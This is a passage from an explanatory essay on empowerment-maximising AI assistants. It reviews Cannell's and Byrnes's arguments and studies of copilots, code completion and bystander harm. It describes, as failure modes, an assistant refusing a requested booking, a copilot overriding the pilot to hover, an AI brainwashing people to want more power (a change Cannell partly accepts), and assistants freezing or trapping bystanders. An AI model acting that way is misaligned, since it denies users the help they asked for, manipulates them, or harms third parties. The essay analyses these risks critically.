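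Du and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person hemmed in by four heavy blocks, which an assistant could move. An assistant that guessed the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded when one of them was right, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither was right, the success rate fell to 55%. The assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps. Empowerment therefore avoids the risk of a wrong guess, but it helps more slowly than a correct guess does.

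This case doesn't depend on psychology, since control could help people whether or not they seek it. The human studies suggest a more ambitious argument, that such an assistant would give people something they already want. It has four premises:

1. People act to raise their empowerment.
2. They do so because they want empowerment.
3. The quantity an assistant computes is the one people pursue.
4. Raising it does not cost them other things they want more.

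### Wanting options and wanting what they bring

People often act as if they were trying to increase their empowerment. Players of the game Little Alchemy favoured elements that lead to many others, although much of this may be because they wanted their next combination to work. For an assistant, why people collect options matters more than the fact that they do, because someone who collects them in order to get something else will eventually want to stop and use them.

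Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that empowering people usually gives them what they want in the long run. People reproduce decades after birth, too far ahead for a young brain to plan. On Cannell's account, evolution therefore gave people drives that approximate empowerment, including curiosity and the desires for knowledge, status and fun. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and love and altruism toward family and allies.

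Cannell also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar things along the way. Money, health and knowledge help with almost any plan, and the further ahead someone plans, the more similar the best plans for different goals become. Cannell therefore argues that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values and that "it simply needs to empower us".

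Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this could mean two things. People might want empowerment and learn that status and fun lead to it, or they might want status and fun directly because evolution favored wants that tended to bring empowerment. Byrnes rejects the first reading because people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it empowers them. People want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI that aimed to empower them would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

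Cannell answered that people, like bacteria and chimpanzees, only act as if they were maximising empowerment, and so conceded most of the second premise. Explaining how a want evolved doesn't change what the person wants. People like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but a glucose drip wouldn't satisfy someone who wants cake.

The experiments also support Byrnes. Fewer people chose the controllable star machine for play than for work, and players became absorbed in hand games whose results they could not influence. Cannell's remaining argument is that empowerment is useful for nearly everything people want later on.

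### Options that exist and options a person can use

Channel capacity counts everything a person's actions could bring about, including results that nobody could achieve on purpose. Cannell gives the example of a string of characters that would give anyone who typed it online today control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. No one can work out the string, but channel capacity still counts control of the money as something a person could bring about.

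The same gap exists in ordinary cases. Suppose one remote control has 64 unlabelled buttons, each of which sets a different pattern of lights, and another has eight labelled ones. The first gives 6 bits of empowerment and the second gives 3. A newcomer can get a chosen pattern only from the second, but an assistant that chose by the number of possible results would give them the first. Tiny Pixels had this problem because it kept the recipes but hid the clues players needed to use them.

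Another commenter on Cannell's post imagined an extreme version in which an AI forces someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every small movement leads to a different future, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but they have no way to pick a future they would like.

Cannell would fix this by counting only the states a person is likely to be able to reach, using a realistic model of what that person can work out. He adds that any powerful AI will have to solve this problem for itself anyway. However, an AI could know its own abilities without knowing which options a particular person would recognise. For that, it would need a model of the person's beliefs, even if it didn't need a model of their goals.

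Working assistants compute a different quantity, because channel capacity takes a lot of computation outside small worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between what the person actually does and what follows, without taking the maximum over everything the person could do. The lamp owner who never moves the reliable dial has no empowerment by this measure, so an assistant that maximised it could take the dial away without lowering it.

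For tests with real people, Du and colleagues needed an even faster calculation, so they had a program try random actions and measured how widely the results varied. A dial that lands at random can score as high as a reliable one, because the score includes variation that the actions didn't cause. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

### Keeping options and spending them

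Little Alchemy cannot show what people would give up for more options, because its players never lose an element. Outside the game, most choices use something up. Taking a job or having a child rules out other ways of living, and people rarely do either to have more options afterwards. A version of the game would show how much people will give up to keep their options open if each combination destroyed its ingredients and some products were delightful but could not be combined further.

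Suppose someone has eight possible plans for the evening, which is 3 bits of empowerment, and asks an assistant to book a restaurant. The restaurant requires payment in advance, and after paying, the person can afford only to eat there or stay at home, which leaves 1 bit. An assistant that maximises the empowerment remaining after its own action will refuse to make the booking. This keeps all eight options open, but the person doesn't get the dinner they asked for. The assistant will also refuse any other plan that costs as much.

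One solution is to measure empowerment from before the request. If the assistant always does as it is told, eight possible requests lead to eight different evenings, which is 3 bits of empowerment. If it always refuses and the person has no other way to book, every request leads to the same evening, which is 0 bits. An assistant scored this way would make the booking, but it would just be following requests, and the proposal was attractive because an assistant could help people who had not told it what they wanted.

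Cannell agrees that a long view favours saving over spending, but suggests using empowerment for a person's long-term interests and learning their short-term wants separately. Going out to dinner will barely change the person's options a month from now, so an assistant that looks that far ahead has little reason to object. But the money could buy other options later, so the assistant's only reason to book a table is that it has learned the person wants to go. It must therefore still find out what the person wants, though perhaps only for the near future, which may well be easier.

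Choosing how far ahead an assistant should look is harder. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant helped a leader through a maze. The assistant blocked the leader's way into a tunnel when it looked only a short way ahead, because the tunnel offered few choices, but when it looked further ahead it stepped aside and let the leader reach a large reward at the end.

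A longer horizon is not always better, though, because it also makes every purchase look like a waste. People want some things tonight and others in ten years, and some want to leave money to their children, which won't increase their own empowerment. Cannell suggests discounting future empowerment at the rate the person discounts the future, but finding that rate requires knowing something about what the person wants. Cannell also warns that heavy discounting makes empowerment a worse guide to the person's goals.

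The assistant might also change the person. Byrnes compares an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and hands them over on Tuesday with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power. Both leave the person with more empowerment from Tuesday on, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would score them differently. Cannell replied that brainwashing would be inefficient, because an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. But an assistant with no other reason to avoid brainwashing would start once it became the more efficient option. Cannell accepts in the post that an AI might eventually alter people's minds to empower them, and expects such changes to be in their long-term interest.

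### What happened when researchers built such assistants

Du and colleagues ran the first test with people. Twenty participants tried to land a spacecraft between two flags in a game, sharing the controls with an AI copilot that could not see the flags. The researchers rewarded one version of the copilot only for successful landings. They gave another version a small bonus for keeping the craft where random actions would lead to widely varying positions.

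Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second, which slowed and steadied the craft. They also rated their control higher with the second (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference in ratings was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This is the restaurant problem again, since a craft can go almost anywhere while it hovers but not after it lands. Cannell has objected that hovering looks good only over a short horizon, because a real craft would run out of fuel and crash. A longer horizon would make the copilot land, but not necessarily where the pilot wanted. The successful copilot avoided the problem because its main reward was for landing. The study therefore supports using empowerment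 to supplement a known goal, but it doesn't test an assistant that doesn't know what the person is trying to do.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Their assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. They trained it as follows:

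1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each successive token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together and keep the longest continuation whose total stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

The version tested on people used a threshold of 1/16, or 0.0625. If the next four tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the running products would be 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036, so the assistant would learn to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs no ratings from people, and another language model, Gemma 3, wrote the programs used for training.

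The method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is only loosely linked to empowerment. It estimates just the uncertainty about a programmer's next token, which sets an upper limit on effective empowerment. A predictable token must therefore have little influence, but an unpredictable one may also have little. For example, a programmer's choice between two equally good variable names is hard to predict but hardly matters. The paper's lay summary describes the training text as what the AI "is confident every human would write", which is a good description of the predictability that the method measures.

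Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model, whose suggestions the researchers capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained model's, and they deleted less of the code they accepted from the trained assistant. Eleven of the 18 found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that split could easily be chance.

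People may simply have liked being interrupted less. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made 333, averaging 82. By these figures, participants accepted fewer of the trained assistant's suggestions in total, about 17 each against 21. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions. Ellis and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulations, with a language model playing the programmer. Their method produced more correct programs than assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation. Still, none of these results measures how much control anyone had, and a preference for a less intrusive autocomplete is weak evidence that people prefer empowerment.

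A further problem is that one person's options often depend on what someone else can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first circulated as *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager and leaves colleagues with nowhere to meet. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, where the user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. One kind of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that.

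The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, maximising empowerment | Bystander disempowered, inferring goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
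| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others it left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. Assistants that inferred goals did at least as much harm as the empowerment assistant in every row, and significantly more in the last two, although the original title suggests that empowerment is to blame. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants froze bystanders to keep them out of the user's way. The empowerment assistant planned around bystanders instead, because its calculation treated their moves as random.

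The middling percentages are hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition, any loss of empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could disempower them in about half the layouts by chance. The 96% figure is much too high to be explained by chance.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally and note that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.
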